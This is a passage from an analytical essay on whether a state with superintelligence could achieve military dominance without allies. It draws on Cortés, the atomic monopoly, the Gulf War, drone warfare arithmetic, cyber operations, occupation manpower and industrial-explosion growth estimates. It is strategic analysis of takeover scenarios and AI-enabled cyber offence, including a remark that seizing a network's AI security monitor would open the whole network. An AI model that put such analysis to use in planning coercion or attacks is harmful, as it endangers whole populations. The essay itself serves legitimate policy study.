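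When readers raised the epidemic, Kokotajlo replied that it also hit the Spaniards' allies, and that Cortés still had to fight his way into the city against a huge army. Both points are true, but his reply leaves out the political damage. The disease killed Cuitláhuac, the ruler who had driven the Spaniards out, after he had been in power for only eighty days. New Aztec rulers normally raided subject towns to reassert their authority, but his young successor had no time to. Cortés won over or defeated those towns one at a time. Local rulers elsewhere were dying too, and Cortés wrote that their people asked him to appoint the replacements. So the epidemic probably helped him most by making it easier to gain allies.

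### Takeover by a small force

Kokotajlo also discusses Francisco Pizarro and Afonso de Albuquerque. Pizarro invaded the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and an epidemic. He seized the emperor, allied with some Inca generals, and ruled through puppets. Albuquerque captured strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal by 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. Some of his enemies had more cannons than he did, and disease played no part in his success. Local allies were crucial to him as well.

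Kokotajlo concludes from these cases that a small force can conquer a much larger region with only a moderate lead in technology and cunning. In his talk he describes military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". Each victory brings in allies for the next battle, sometimes including the beaten rival. He argues against the idea that a conqueror must be stronger than everyone else combined. Paul Christiano's estimate that a small team would need a 10,000-fold jump in productivity rests on much the same idea. If Kokotajlo is right, the conqueror needs far less, because it can use part of the world to defeat the rest.

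He admits that he is not a historian and that three cases prove nothing about AI. When a listener at the talk asked about conquistadors who failed, he guessed that between six and twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. Pizarro and Cortés nearly met the same end. Historians also reject the quick victory that makes the story so striking. *The three greatest myths* points out that in August 1521 about 1,000 Spaniards were very far from controlling Mexico, and that Tlaxcala and another city-state, Tetzcoco, seemed best placed to dominate the region. Spaniards and their native allies went on fighting in and around the old empire for another 26 years. Pizarro's successors did not complete their hold on Peru until 1572. Albuquerque wanted only the ports, so he is not an example of ruling an empire.

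Cortés could not have taken Tenochtitlan alone, but he had no allies in Mexico when he landed. He recruited people who hated the Aztecs, and he frightened others into helping him. Allies might therefore be unable to restrain a superintelligent state by withdrawing their support, because a strong enough state might find or coerce new partners near each target. A state can also break its promises to partners that have served their purpose, as Spain did with the Tlaxcalans. Carballo explains that they expected an empire like those they knew, which collected tribute and left local politics alone, while Spain was building one that it would govern directly. The Tlaxcalans bargained for partial autonomy during the rest of the century, but the Spaniards broke their treaties with their allies.

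### The American atomic monopoly

The atomic bomb was a much larger leap in destructive power than anything the Spaniards had, and for four years only the United States had it. But the country had very few bombs. Declassified figures put the stockpile at 9 in mid-1946, 13 a year later and about 50 in mid-1948. The military did not keep the bombs assembled, and a team of 39 men needed more than two days to put one together. In early 1948 only about thirty bombers could carry them.

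Those bombers were B-29s, which could attack a target perhaps 2,000 miles away and return. Moscow is more than 4,000 miles from Maine but only about 1,500 from eastern England. In 1946 American and British air chiefs agreed informally to prepare several English airfields for B-29s, and war plans also counted on the British-controlled Suez area and on Okinawa, which American troops occupied. The United States could have struck alone by sending crews on one-way flights. By 1949, mid-air refuelling and the much longer-ranged B-36 were starting to make return flights possible, but neither was available in large numbers before the monopoly ended.

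Partners helped build the bomb itself. Most of the uranium for the wartime programme came from the Belgian Congo, and British scientists worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the weapons. One of them, Klaus Fuchs, passed the design to the Soviet Union. Soviet scientists would have built a bomb without him, but probably a year or two later.

In May 1949 a committee of officers from the three American services, led by Air Force general Hubert Harmon, assessed a plan to attack 70 Soviet cities with 133 atomic bombs. The Harmon Report assumed that every bomb would be delivered successfully. It estimated that the attack would kill as many as 2.7 million people, injure another 4 million and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. That death toll is about a tenth of the Soviet Union's in the Second World War.

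Even then, the committee did not expect the Soviet Union to surrender. It thought the bombing would not destroy communism or seriously weaken the leadership's hold on the population, and would make most Soviet citizens more willing to fight. The Soviet army could still advance quickly into parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and Asia, although shortages would weaken it as the war went on. Nevertheless, the committee considered early atomic attack the only way to do serious damage quickly, and it recommended preparing to deliver as many bombs as possible.

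The report helps explain why the atomic monopoly did not give the United States control over the Soviet Union. An American president could threaten terrible damage, but the Soviet army could respond by occupying countries the United States wanted to protect and whose territory it needed. The United States had also demobilised most of its army. So the partners that made an atomic offensive practical also gave the Soviet Union something to threaten. A government that cared less about Western Europe would have been harder to deter this way, but would also have had less reason to fight and fewer places to fight from.

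The American atomic monopoly was not much more useful for coercion. It did not stop Stalin from blockading West Berlin in June 1948. The United States sent B-29s to Britain as a warning, though these could not carry atomic bombs. American and British transport aircraft supplied the city until Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949, and British aircraft carried about a quarter of the cargo. The monopoly may have discouraged him from shooting the transports down.

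The Harmon committee's pessimism depended on the number of bombs. By 1953 the United States had more than 1,000, which could have done far more damage than the attack planned in 1949. But the Soviet Union had tested its first bomb in August 1949, so the arsenal grew large only after the American monopoly had ended. A state with superintelligence would face the same problem if it could design decisive weapons long before it could build enough of them.

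### The Gulf War

In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War to show what a military lead of 20 to 30 years can do. Iraq's army was the world's fourth largest, dug in and roughly equal in numbers to the American-led coalition, which destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. Aschenbrenner gives 292 coalition dead against 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis, and 31 coalition tanks lost against more than 3,000. He credits guided weapons, early stealth aircraft, and better sensors and tank sights, none of which he considers "godlike".

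Those figures slightly simplify the contrast. About half of the American deaths came from accidents and other causes outside combat, and estimates of Iraqi deaths vary widely, with some well below 20,000. The ground war also followed more than five weeks of bombing. But the victory would still look lopsided after any reasonable correction.

Stephen Biddle, a political scientist, disputes the explanation in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996). The coalition lost fewer than one soldier in 3,000, a far lower rate than Israel or Germany suffered in their quickest victories. Biddle argues that neither technology nor Iraqi incompetence would have produced this result by itself. Many Iraqi crews parked their tanks behind loose piles of sand instead of digging them into the ground. The piles did not stop American shells, and they made the tanks easier to find. Iraqi units also often failed to post guards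 far enough forward, so American tanks surprised them. Thermal sights let American gunners see through dust and smoke and exploit these mistakes before the Iraqis could recover.

Biddle points out that some coalition units with much older equipment also suffered few losses, including American marines in M60 tanks, a design from around 1960. He also used computer simulations of 73 Easting, a battle in which a small American armoured force destroyed a much larger Iraqi one. American losses rose sharply when the analysts corrected the Iraqi errors or removed the American thermal sights. Simulations depend on their assumptions, and critics questioned how much Biddle could infer from a single battle. But the marines' low losses are hard to explain if only the lead in technology mattered.

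His argument weakens Aschenbrenner's comparison without refuting it. A similar lead over a skilled opponent would probably still bring victory, but with heavier losses. Superintelligence might improve planning and training as well as weapons, which would widen the skill gap that Biddle thinks was necessary. But an opponent with merely good AI could avoid some of the Iraqis' mistakes, such as leaving a flank unguarded or a tank in plain view.

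The coalition's partners mattered most before the fighting began. Kuwait has land borders only with Iraq and Saudi Arabia, so an army needed Saudi territory to drive Iraq out. The United States spent more than five months moving over half a million troops to the region, mainly through large Saudi ports and airfields, and Saudi Arabia supplied much of their fuel, water and transport. Saddam Hussein, Iraq's ruler, did not attack during the buildup, which was arguably his worst mistake. Around 200,000 troops from other countries joined the Americans, including a British armoured division and Egyptian, Syrian and French forces.

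In 1991, the United States could attack Iraq without Saudi help. On the first night of the war, seven B-52 bombers flew from Louisiana, fired 35 cruise missiles and returned home after about 35 hours in the air. Aircraft carriers could have launched more strikes. But five weeks of bombing did not drive the Iraqi army from Kuwait, even with hundreds of aircraft on Saudi runways. Without Saudi Arabia, the Americans would have had to land from the sea on a mined coast, and two of their warships struck mines that February even though they were not attempting a landing. The Americans might still have won, but probably more slowly and with many more dead.

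Saudi territory was the partner contribution the United States needed most in the 1991 Gulf War. The war cost about $61 billion, and other governments paid roughly $54 billion of it, mostly Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Japan and Germany. The United States could have paid the full cost itself, since it was only about 1 percent of American output that year. The allied forces were useful but not essential, because Americans made up most of the troops and did most of the fighting.

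The partners also limited what the victory could achieve. Their shared aim was to free Kuwait, and President George H. W. Bush later said that one reason he did not go on to Baghdad was that the coalition would probably have collapsed. Saddam remained in power for another twelve years. The United States would have had more freedom to remove him if it had acted alone, but it would then have had to govern Iraq without the partners' help.

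### Why the precedents may mislead

In each case the new weapons were best at killing people or destroying equipment, and partners made up for a shortage of people or of places to operate from. A larger lead in weapons would not necessarily have fixed either shortage. Cortés would still have needed allies to feed his men if he had brought more cannons, and the United States would still have needed bases closer to Moscow than Maine if its bomb had been more powerful. The side with the better weapons could sometimes do without a particular partner, but only the United States in 1991 came close to being able to win without any.

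A superintelligent state might be different, because none of these leaders had a technology that could replace labour, industry and research. Cortés had steel weapons but still needed more soldiers. The United States still needed people to build bombers and do physics when it had atomic bombs, and to unload ships when it had thermal sights. In the industrial explosion that Aschenbrenner expects, robots would do all of this work, the leader's economy could grow by tens of percent a year, and its factories could produce billions of drones. A state with that capacity could build an army instead of recruiting one as Cortés did, and could build enough long-range aircraft to make up for missing runways. It could also keep improving its weapons while rivals copied the old ones, so a leak like Fuchs's might do less to close the gap.

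These precedents are therefore weak evidence that a state would need allies after an industrial explosion. They are better evidence about the period before it, when the state might have brilliant plans and a few extraordinary weapons but an otherwise ordinary army. It would still need partners to guard captured towns and provide air bases.

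## Autonomous weapons and cyber operations as substitutes for allied forces

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. A superpower with enough of these weapons might not need the soldiers, pilots and warships that its allies now send. It might also use AI to break into an enemy's computers from home and do some damage that would otherwise require aircraft within reach of the target.

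Autonomy mainly reduces the number of people a military needs. An operator who can fly only one remotely piloted drone might supervise dozens that fly themselves. Kathleen Hicks, then the American deputy secretary of defense, said that "attritable" systems, which are cheap enough for commanders to accept losing them, would cost less, put fewer people in the line of fire and be easier to update (quoted in Hinote and Ryan 2024). A government that loses few soldiers has less reason to want allies to share the casualties.

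AI can speed up planning too. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the war on Iran, and Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) reports that they used AI to combine intelligence, rank targets and plan groups of strikes. Iran's government survived anyway. Faster planning lets a force attack more targets in a day only if it has enough aircraft and bombs.

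Autonomy alone does not increase a weapon's range, payload or fuel capacity. The Shahed, an Iranian-designed drone that Russia has fired at Ukraine in large numbers, flies into its target with about 50 kilograms of explosive at less than 200 kilometres an hour. A Tomahawk cruise missile carries about 450 kilograms at nearly 900 kilometres an hour. A better computer could steer the Shahed around air defences, but it would still take nine Shaheds to deliver as much explosive as one Tomahawk. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, concluded from the war in Ukraine that the special value of drones is that they can cheaply circle an area until a target appears. They expect better technology to blur the line between drones and cruise missiles. But a drone with a cruise missile's speed and payload would need a similar engine and as much fuel, so it would lose some of its price advantage.

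A superpower also has to transport its drones to the war. A Shahed weighs about 200 kilograms, so launching 1,000 a day would use about 200 tonnes of drones. By weight alone, three large transport aircraft could carry that, and an armoured division on the move can burn more than that in fuel each day. Fighting with drones may therefore require less transport than fighting with tanks. But drones of this kind need launch sites within roughly 2,000 kilometres of the target, so a distant superpower would still need a base in the region or a fleet of ships to launch them from.

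### How far autonomy has gone in Ukraine

Both sides in Ukraine use drones that have mostly depended on human operators. Paul Scharre, an American analyst of military AI who visited in 2024, explained in *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence* that human pilots were flying most of them remotely. An enemy can defeat such a drone by jamming its communications link. By mid-2026, many Ukrainian drones could fly the last several hundred metres to a target on their own after losing the link. A person has usually picked the target by then, so these drones do not fully meet the definition of an autonomous weapon. Most others still had a remote pilot or used simple automation, such as following a preset route.

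The war is therefore better evidence about cheap weapons than about autonomous ones. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* cites open-source trackers that recorded about 2,800 strikes through mid-2024 by the Lancet, a Russian drone that circles and then dives into its target. Each Lancet cost $30,000 to $35,000, while the vehicles and guns it destroyed were often worth millions. All 2,800 would have cost at most $98 million, compared with about $80 million for one F-35 fighter. These figures favor the Lancet, because many recorded strikes only damaged their targets and trackers are likely to miss failed launches. Even so, if only one recorded strike in ten destroyed a target worth $2 million, those targets were worth more than five times the cost of the 2,800 Lancets.

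Full autonomy would matter most where jamming is too heavy for remote control. The Belfer Center's *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan* argues that American forces defending the island would need fully autonomous weapons because communications might be impossible. A *Foreign Affairs* essay, reposted by Digitpatrox, warns against preparing for China by copying Ukraine, where two land armies have fought a long and inconclusive war of attrition. Drones that can fly only a few kilometres are little use across 100 miles of sea. The essay accepts that small drones have transformed infantry combat and that the US Army lags behind Russia and China in using them and, more worryingly, in stopping them.

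### When the larger force wins

The RAND report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026) offers a framework and a preliminary assessment of what would happen to warfare if human brainpower stopped being a bottleneck. It covers four competitions: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence.

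In an example from ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won*, 950 simpler drones defeat 300 autonomous fighters, even though each fighter is nine times as lethal as a drone. The result follows from a formula that the English engineer Frederick Lanchester devised during the First World War.

Lanchester's square law assumes that every aircraft can shoot at any enemy aircraft. Each side then loses aircraft at a rate that depends on how many enemies are still flying and how effective each one is. Let *F* be the number of fighters and *D* the number of drones. In suitable units of time, the drones shoot down *D* fighters per unit and the fighters shoot down 9*F* drones. 9*F*² and *D*² therefore both fall at the same rate, 18*FD*, and the difference between them stays constant. The fighters win if 9*F*² is larger at the start, and the drones win if *D*² is larger.

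The fighters' score is 9 × 300² = 810,000, and the drones' score is 950² = 902,500. When no fighters remain, the difference of 92,500 equals the square of the number of drones left, which is about 304.

A larger force benefits twice, because it fires more shots and gives the enemy more targets. According to *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, a force twice as large was twice as powerful before machine guns and modern artillery, and four times as powerful afterwards. In this battle, 646 drones and 300 fighters are lost, a ratio of about two to one. The loss ratio would match the fighters' nine-to-one advantage in lethality only if the two sides kept equal numbers in the air.

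The figure of nine comes from RAND's estimate that the Me 262, a German jet of the Second World War, was about nine times as lethal as the American P-51D Mustang. Under the square law, which multiplies a force's quality by the square of its numbers, three times as many Mustangs would have cancelled that advantage. The study treats nine to one as about the best any side can achieve against a sophisticated opponent. That limit is a weak basis for predicting what superintelligence could do, because people designed every aircraft in the historical record. In the Gulf War the coalition destroyed about a hundred Iraqi tanks for every one it lost, although Stephen Biddle showed that Iraqi mistakes were a large part of the reason.

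AI makes it cheaper to field the larger force. An autonomous aircraft needs no cockpit or ejection seat, and its owner can store it for years instead of paying a pilot to train in it. According to ScienceBlog, the study estimates that China's crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie would. If the 950 drones cost as much as Valkyries and the 300 fighters as much as J-20s, the winning drone force would cost about a third less than the losing fighter force. With equal budgets, the more expensive aircraft would have to be more than 22 times as lethal as the drones to win.

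Distance can reverse the result, because a force's strength under the square law depends on how many of its aircraft fight at once. Suppose the drones come from so far away that they arrive in four equal waves. Each wave scores about 56,400, for a total of only about 225,600. The 300 fighters destroy all the drones while losing about 45 aircraft. A superpower with a huge drone force could face this problem if it lost its nearby bases.

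| Battle, in which each advanced aircraft is nine times as lethal as a simple one | Winner | Aircraft left |
|---|---|---|
| 300 advanced against 950 simple, all at once | Simple | About 304 |
| 300 advanced against 900 simple, all at once | Neither | None |
| 300 advanced against 950 simple, in four waves | Advanced | About 255 |
| 950 advanced against 950 simple, all at once | Advanced | About 896 |

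The last row is closest to what believers in an industrial explosion expect. A state that could build better weapons, and as many of them as its enemy, would lose only about 6 percent of its force while destroying the enemy's. Greater numbers alone give no lasting lead if rivals can match them. *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution* (Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) suggests that large numbers of cheap uncrewed systems could let the United States defeat a major power with a larger force. That would be much harder if the major power also built them, and China already makes most of the world's small commercial drones. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) warns that the United States is especially exposed to cheap weapons because it has put so much of its money into aircraft carriers, advanced fighters and missile defences.

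The same arithmetic gives a rough value for allied forces. Suppose a superpower has 1,000 drones and its allies contribute 250 of the same quality. If the allies stay at home, the combined score falls by 36 percent. The superpower could offset the loss by building 250 more drones or by making each of its own about 56 percent more lethal. Both are plausible for a state with superintelligence and time to build. The estimate leaves out allied bases and depends on Lanchester's assumptions, which real battles have matched unevenly.

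### Hiding and command

A larger force still has to find its targets. Burdette and colleagues expect AI to help the side that is hiding, partly through "fog of war machines", their term for AI systems that plan deception. These systems could move decoys, produce false radio traffic, and time troop movements for when no satellite is overhead. If an army puts out nine convincing decoys for each real missile launcher, an attacker who cannot tell them apart needs ten missiles to be sure of destroying one launcher.

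The paper also gives a mathematical reason for doubting that AI could sort out the confusion. Combining data from many sensors into one picture is NP-hard, meaning nobody knows a method that always solves large cases quickly, and most computer scientists believe none exists. AI could still succeed in practice, though without a guarantee, because computers routinely find good answers to many NP-hard problems. The stronger argument is that even a superintelligence cannot analyse information it does not have. A state with a large enough industry could build more sensors to collect some of the missing information.

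Edward Geist, who co-wrote the report, has argued for years that AI will make deception more effective. He and Marjory Blumenthal published an early version of the argument in War on the Rocks in 2019, and Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* cites him as an example of a more cautious view of what AI will reveal on a battlefield. These three sources therefore should not be counted as independent findings. There is separate evidence that armies are taking the idea seriously. *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) describes Chinese troops learning to change how vehicles look to cameras, radar and heat sensors so that an enemy's AI misidentifies them.

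According to the RAND paper, senior commanders will probably still set objectives and local units will still decide how to meet them, because each level knows things the other does not. The paper rejects both a single AI general directing everything and swarms that decide everything for themselves. Allies now supply some of the local knowledge, such as which roads flood in spring or which mayors will cooperate. Drones can photograph the roads, but finding out whether a mayor will cooperate usually involves talking to people.

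### Decisive surprise weapons

The discussion so far assumes recognisable weapons, but superintelligence might invent new kinds. Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that this possibility is why a small lead matters. A rival cannot prepare decoys against a weapon it has never imagined, and if the attacker uses the weapon everywhere at once, the rival has no time to study it. In the past, countermeasures usually came from an enemy who had survived the first encounter.

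Alex Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, argues in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) that analysts exaggerate both how much better and how much faster AGI's decisions could be than people's.

Better decisions help less than expected because enemies learn to be unpredictable. In game theory, a player who chooses at random among several good options leaves the opponent with no single winning response. Weisiger argues that even a perfect intelligence would therefore lose a good part of the time. His example is the German conquest of France in 1940, which depended on deceiving the French and British about where the main attack would come. If their generals had understood sooner and sent troops towards the Ardennes, they could have cut off and surrounded the German army. An AGI might have found the best gamble available, but that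 gamble could still have failed.

The argument from unpredictability is weaker against a state with far more weapons, because randomness protects a defender only while the attacker has too few weapons to cover all the options. If a defender hides its headquarters at random in one of ten places, an attacker with one missile succeeds one time in ten, however intelligent it is, while an attacker with ten missiles succeeds every time.

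Weisiger accepts that drone swarms acting faster than people could overwhelm local defences. But he points to Ukraine, where both sides answered the growth in drones with jamming equipment and plain netting. He argues that whatever gives one side an advantage becomes the other side's main target, and that modern firepower is so heavy that no system survives for long near the front. An army that relied on AGI would need to replace its systems constantly, and the rate of resupply would limit what it could do. He expects AGI to give a real advantage over an advanced army without it, but a smaller one than most forecasts suggest, because lesser AI would already allow faster decisions.

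His account fits a war that lasts months, in which both sides can adapt. It applies less well to a surprise attack that succeeds on the first day. But the attacker cannot fully test the weapon against the real target beforehand. James Fearon makes this point about disarming a nuclear power in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), and it also applies to conventional surprise attacks. Simulations would help only to the extent that the attacker knows the enemy's equipment and habits.

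Rivals may also get some warning. In ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz questions the assumption that a country either has AGI or lacks it, and that having it immediately brings a jump in military capability. If the capability arrives in stages, other governments will see early versions of the new weapons and can start on countermeasures. Armed forces also have to learn to use new weapons. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of the American and Japanese navies, which both had advanced aircraft carriers. The Americans gained a decisive advantage by organising and using theirs better. CSET's doubts about AI now look dated, and a superintelligence could presumably work out good tactics quickly. Officers would still have to trust those tactics enough to follow them, or hand command to the AI.

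### Cyber operations

A cyberattack needs no runway or overflight permission, so it is the most attractive way to fight without allies. Weisiger also considers cyber operations the area where AGI could most plausibly do much better than people, because it might find and exploit software flaws far more effectively.

Testers such as the UK government's AI Security Institute can measure how far a model gets when it attacks a simulated network. Success would show that the model can carry out a complicated intrusion, but not that a state could use it to defeat a country. Unlike a thief, who can keep trying until one attempt works, a state that wants to disarm an enemy has to disable many separate systems at about the same time. If it needs to disable ten air-defence networks in the same hour and has an independent 90 percent chance against each, its chance of disabling all ten is only about 35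 percent.

A real government can also respond in ways that are hard to reproduce on a test range. Its technicians can disconnect machines, restore them from backups or go back to telephones and paper. Some important systems have no connection to outside networks, a separation known as an air gap, and Weisiger thinks even AGI would have no reliable way around one. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, did cross an air gap at an Iranian nuclear plant, probably on a memory stick, and damaged around 1,000 centrifuges. But the operation took years to prepare and only delayed the Iranian programme. Russia, which is among the most capable cyber powers, has not managed to disable Ukrainian society either, despite its strong motive to do so.

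In the longer run, Burdette and colleagues expect AI to help cyber defenders more than attackers. At present a defender has to protect millions of lines of code, and an attacker needs to find only one flaw in them. AI could remove many flaws before software is released. But the AI systems would themselves become targets, and an intruder who took over a network's AI security monitor could reach everything it protects.

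The leading state might still gain a temporary advantage by using its best AI to repair its own software first and then attacking countries that still run unpatched software. It could then steal secrets, cut power or interrupt an army's communications for days. This would make an invasion easier, but most rifles, mines and artillery pieces work without a network, so some force would still have to deal with the people using them.

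### Occupying a country

Ruling a defeated country takes more people than beating its army. The usual yardstick comes from RAND analyst James Quinlivan's 1995 paper, *Force Requirements in Stability Operations*. It compared past operations and found that the British had needed about 20 soldiers and local police for every 1,000 inhabitants in Malaya and Northern Ireland. At that ratio, a country of 90 million people, about the population of Iran, would require 1.8 million. The entire American active-duty force is about 1.3 million. If each unit spent one year in three abroad, keeping 1.8 million in place would take a total force of 5.4 million.

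The ratio of 20 security personnel per 1,000 residents is a rule of thumb drawn from a few cases, and the number required depends heavily on how many people resist. In the American zone of Germany after 1945, a constabulary of about two per 1,000 kept order among a population that had mostly stopped fighting. British forces kept roughly 20 per 1,000 in Northern Ireland for years, but the violence continued for about three decades, so that ratio may contain a rebellion without ending it.

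Robots could do much of the work of an occupying army, because many of its soldiers guard bridges and depots, stand at checkpoints or watch roads. If each person works 42 hours a week, 1.8 million people can keep only 450,000 on duty at a time. A robot that needs two hours of charging a day is available for 22, so about 490,000 robots could fill the same posts. Their attention would not lapse from boredom, and they would not need to go home after a year. AI surveillance could also read messages, recognise faces and track vehicles, so a small team could watch a city that once needed thousands of patrols.

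Surveillance works best for a government that already controls the country. It has identity records, telephone companies, and informants who expect it to stay in power. An occupier would have to seize or rebuild all of this while residents tried to mislead it. China had these advantages and still recruited large numbers of extra police for its surveillance campaign in Xinjiang. Cameras can identify a suspect, but someone has to make the arrest, search the house without starting a riot, and decide whether the informant was lying to settle a debt. Other officials have to settle land disputes, run courts, and keep the water running. Robots with superintelligent software might eventually do most of these jobs well enough, but residents could still refuse to accept their authority.

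Weisiger thinks the real obstacle is refusal, and he does not blame the American failures in Afghanistan and Iraq on a lack of military power. He doubts that any message, however well an AI phrased it, could persuade people to act against their core interests. He expects AI propaganda to backfire, because people would resist more if they suspected a machine had written it. But Quinlivan's ratio suggests that the occupation of Iraq was short of personnel. Iraq had about 25 million people in 2003 and so needed roughly 500,000 security personnel. The American-led coalition never had half that many foreign troops there, and it had disbanded the Iraqi army. Robots would help if this shortage caused much of the failure, but they would help much less if Iraqis mainly objected to foreign rule.

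*Ghost in the Machine* (2025) argues that Western countries put too much faith in uncrewed systems and will still need large numbers of people in a major war. This argument is more convincing for occupation than for an air battle. If machines did three-quarters of the work of occupying the country of 90 million, the occupier would still need 450,000 people, more than twice the peak US force in Iraq. Rotation would raise that number further. Occupiers have usually filled such gaps by hiring local police and soldiers, who know the language and the neighbourhoods. But these recruits are also partners, and they can desert, sell information or change sides.

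## How fast a military buildup could go after superintelligence

A state that has just built superintelligence would still have to design new weapons, build and equip factories, and produce weapons that work when soldiers use them before its arsenal could replace its allies. More intelligence would shorten all three steps, especially design.

### Which delays intelligence shortens

Much of design is calculation and simulation, which an AI can do quickly and repeatedly. MacAskill and Moorhouse of Forethought expect research to speed up most in fields like this, and least where experiments are slow or expensive. In their model, extra researchers bring diminishing returns, so an immediate tenfold speed-up in research takes about 21 times the effort if thinking is the only input. If equipment and physical work make up 30 percent of the input and do not grow, it takes about 80 times as much thinking.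 A millionfold increase in AI researchers would easily supply that.

The weak point is the assumption that more thinking can always make up for a missing experiment. MacAskill and Moorhouse also try a more pessimistic formula, in which progress depends on experiments that must be done one after another. Under that formula, having ten million times as many researchers makes research only about 13 times as fast, and less than that once new ideas become harder to find. Weapons designers would also have to wait for some experiments. Before the Second World War, the US Navy saved money by hardly testing its Mark 14 torpedo, and submarine crews spent almost two years of the war proving that it ran too deep and often failed to explode. A superintelligence might have found the faults by studying the design, but a government would still want to flight-test a new missile before relying on it.

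The time needed to build a factory varies by country. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, found that a new factory usually takes 10 to 12 months in China, or six to nine at best, and two years or more in most Western countries. American firms can refit an existing car plant in six to ten months. An AI could draw up the plans overnight and schedule building crews so that they don't wait for one another. The gap between China and the West also suggests that much of the delay comes from permits and contractors, which a determined government could deal with even without AI. But a factory cannot open until its precision machines have been made and delivered.

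An American order for the JASSM, a stealthy cruise missile launched from aircraft, takes about 53 months to complete, according to *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* by Park of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Officials need about six months to sign the contract, the first missile arrives 36 months later, and the last arrives 11 months after that. The wait for a first missile used to be about 24 months but grew when orders exceeded capacity, according to CSIS's *Last Rounds?*. Perhaps a year of the current wait is therefore a backlog that more factories would remove.

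Suppose a weapon needs four years of design, two years of factory building, and three and a half years of production and testing. If AI speeds up design tenfold and changes nothing else, the total falls from nine and a half years to just under six. The state needs far more workers and machines to arm much faster than that.

AI has already changed how people do research, but nobody has a good measure of how much faster it has made them. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, writes that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code, and that AI systems have begun to produce original proofs of long-standing open problems in mathematics. He also says he has tried to automate his own job and failed. Writing code is only part of research, so if it took up 40 percent of a researcher's time and AI cut that to nothing, research would go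 about 1.7 times as fast. Impressions of speed are also unreliable. In a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them 19 percent slower. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the trial is weak evidence of their effect today, but it is a reason to be wary of estimates that aren't based on measurements.

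### The industrial explosion

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought explain in *The industrial explosion* (2025) how physical output could grow rapidly after AI has automated cognitive work.

At first, people still do the physical work, under AI direction. The AI plans factories, finds faults and tells a new welder through an earpiece what an expert would do next. Office workers whose jobs AI has taken can move to factories and building sites. Davidson and Hadshar think this could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. If it took three years, output would double about every 11 months.

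Robots then replace the human workers. Until now, a country that kept building machines eventually ran out of people to operate them, but factories can make more robots. Once robots can also mine the ore, build the factories and assemble more robots, the system can copy itself. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that it could do so about once a year with current physical technology.

Later doublings in the number of robot factories would probably be quicker, because manufacturers improve with practice. In the 1930s the engineer Theodore Wright found that the labour needed to build an aircraft fell by about 20 percent each time the total number built doubled. If robot factories improved at that rate, and all of the improvement went into faster copying, the first doubling would take 12 months, the second 9.6 and the third 7.7. A superintelligence might learn more than people do from each robot it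 built. Short doubling times would then arrive sooner, but this might be a one-time gain that leaves the later pattern much the same.

In the final stage, microscopic machines would build things almost atom by atom. *When will AI transform the physical world?* (Davidson and MacAskill) discusses the case for doubling times of a week. Bacteria can copy themselves in under an hour, so fast replication is physically possible, but nobody has made an artificial microbe that can build a drone. This stage is too speculative to count on in the first years after superintelligence.

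Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, reaches a similar figure for robot factories using the American government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He calculates how fast the economy could grow if robots did all the labour. Growth then depends on how much new equipment the existing equipment can make. If each dollar's worth of factories and robots produced about 70 cents' worth more every year, after replacing worn-out equipment, the stock would double in roughly a year. Binder finds that the whole economy could grow at about that rate, or double in well under two years once he allows for construction time.

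The price of robots has little effect on Binder's estimate of the growth rate. He supposes that a robot costs $30,000 and works around the clock, replacing labour that costs $30 an hour, so it pays for itself in six weeks. Even if robots and chips cost ten times as much, his growth rate would hardly change.

But nearly all of this economy's output has to be reinvested in growth. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce. Weapons would count as consumption too, since they can't be used to produce more goods. Binder calculates that if only half of output were reinvested, the economy would double every 20 months. A state that wanted to arm quickly would therefore do best to build factories first and weapons last. But it would be poorly armed in the meantime, when its rivals had the most reason to attack.

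### Slower estimates and physical limits

Yearly doubling applies to an economy that robots already run, and Binder expects the transition to that economy to be slower. Today's factories make plenty of consumer goods but few robots, and the machine tools for making more are scarce. He estimates that total production would take several years to double for the first time. Electricity generation would take about four years to double, because power plants need so much capital, and another two years to double again.

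He worries less about raw materials. Mining is only about 1 percent of output, so even a large rise in its costs would barely slow growth. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold. At today's costs, an economy that also chose not to burn coal and gas would take closer to two years than one to double. Some work might still require people, but if one task in 20 did, workers released from the other 19 could do it until output had grown 20-fold.

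In a study published by the research organisation Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière looked for the parts that would run out first. For humanoid robots, these are precision reducers, the small gearboxes that turn a motor's speed into the strength to move a limb. The world made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. Existing reducer production would cap output at around 500,000 a year, even if every suitable reducer went into a humanoid. If demand jumped at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think the world could plausibly be making 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They assume that people run the factories, and they leave out robots building robots, so superintelligence could beat these numbers, though it would still need enough gearboxes to be made.

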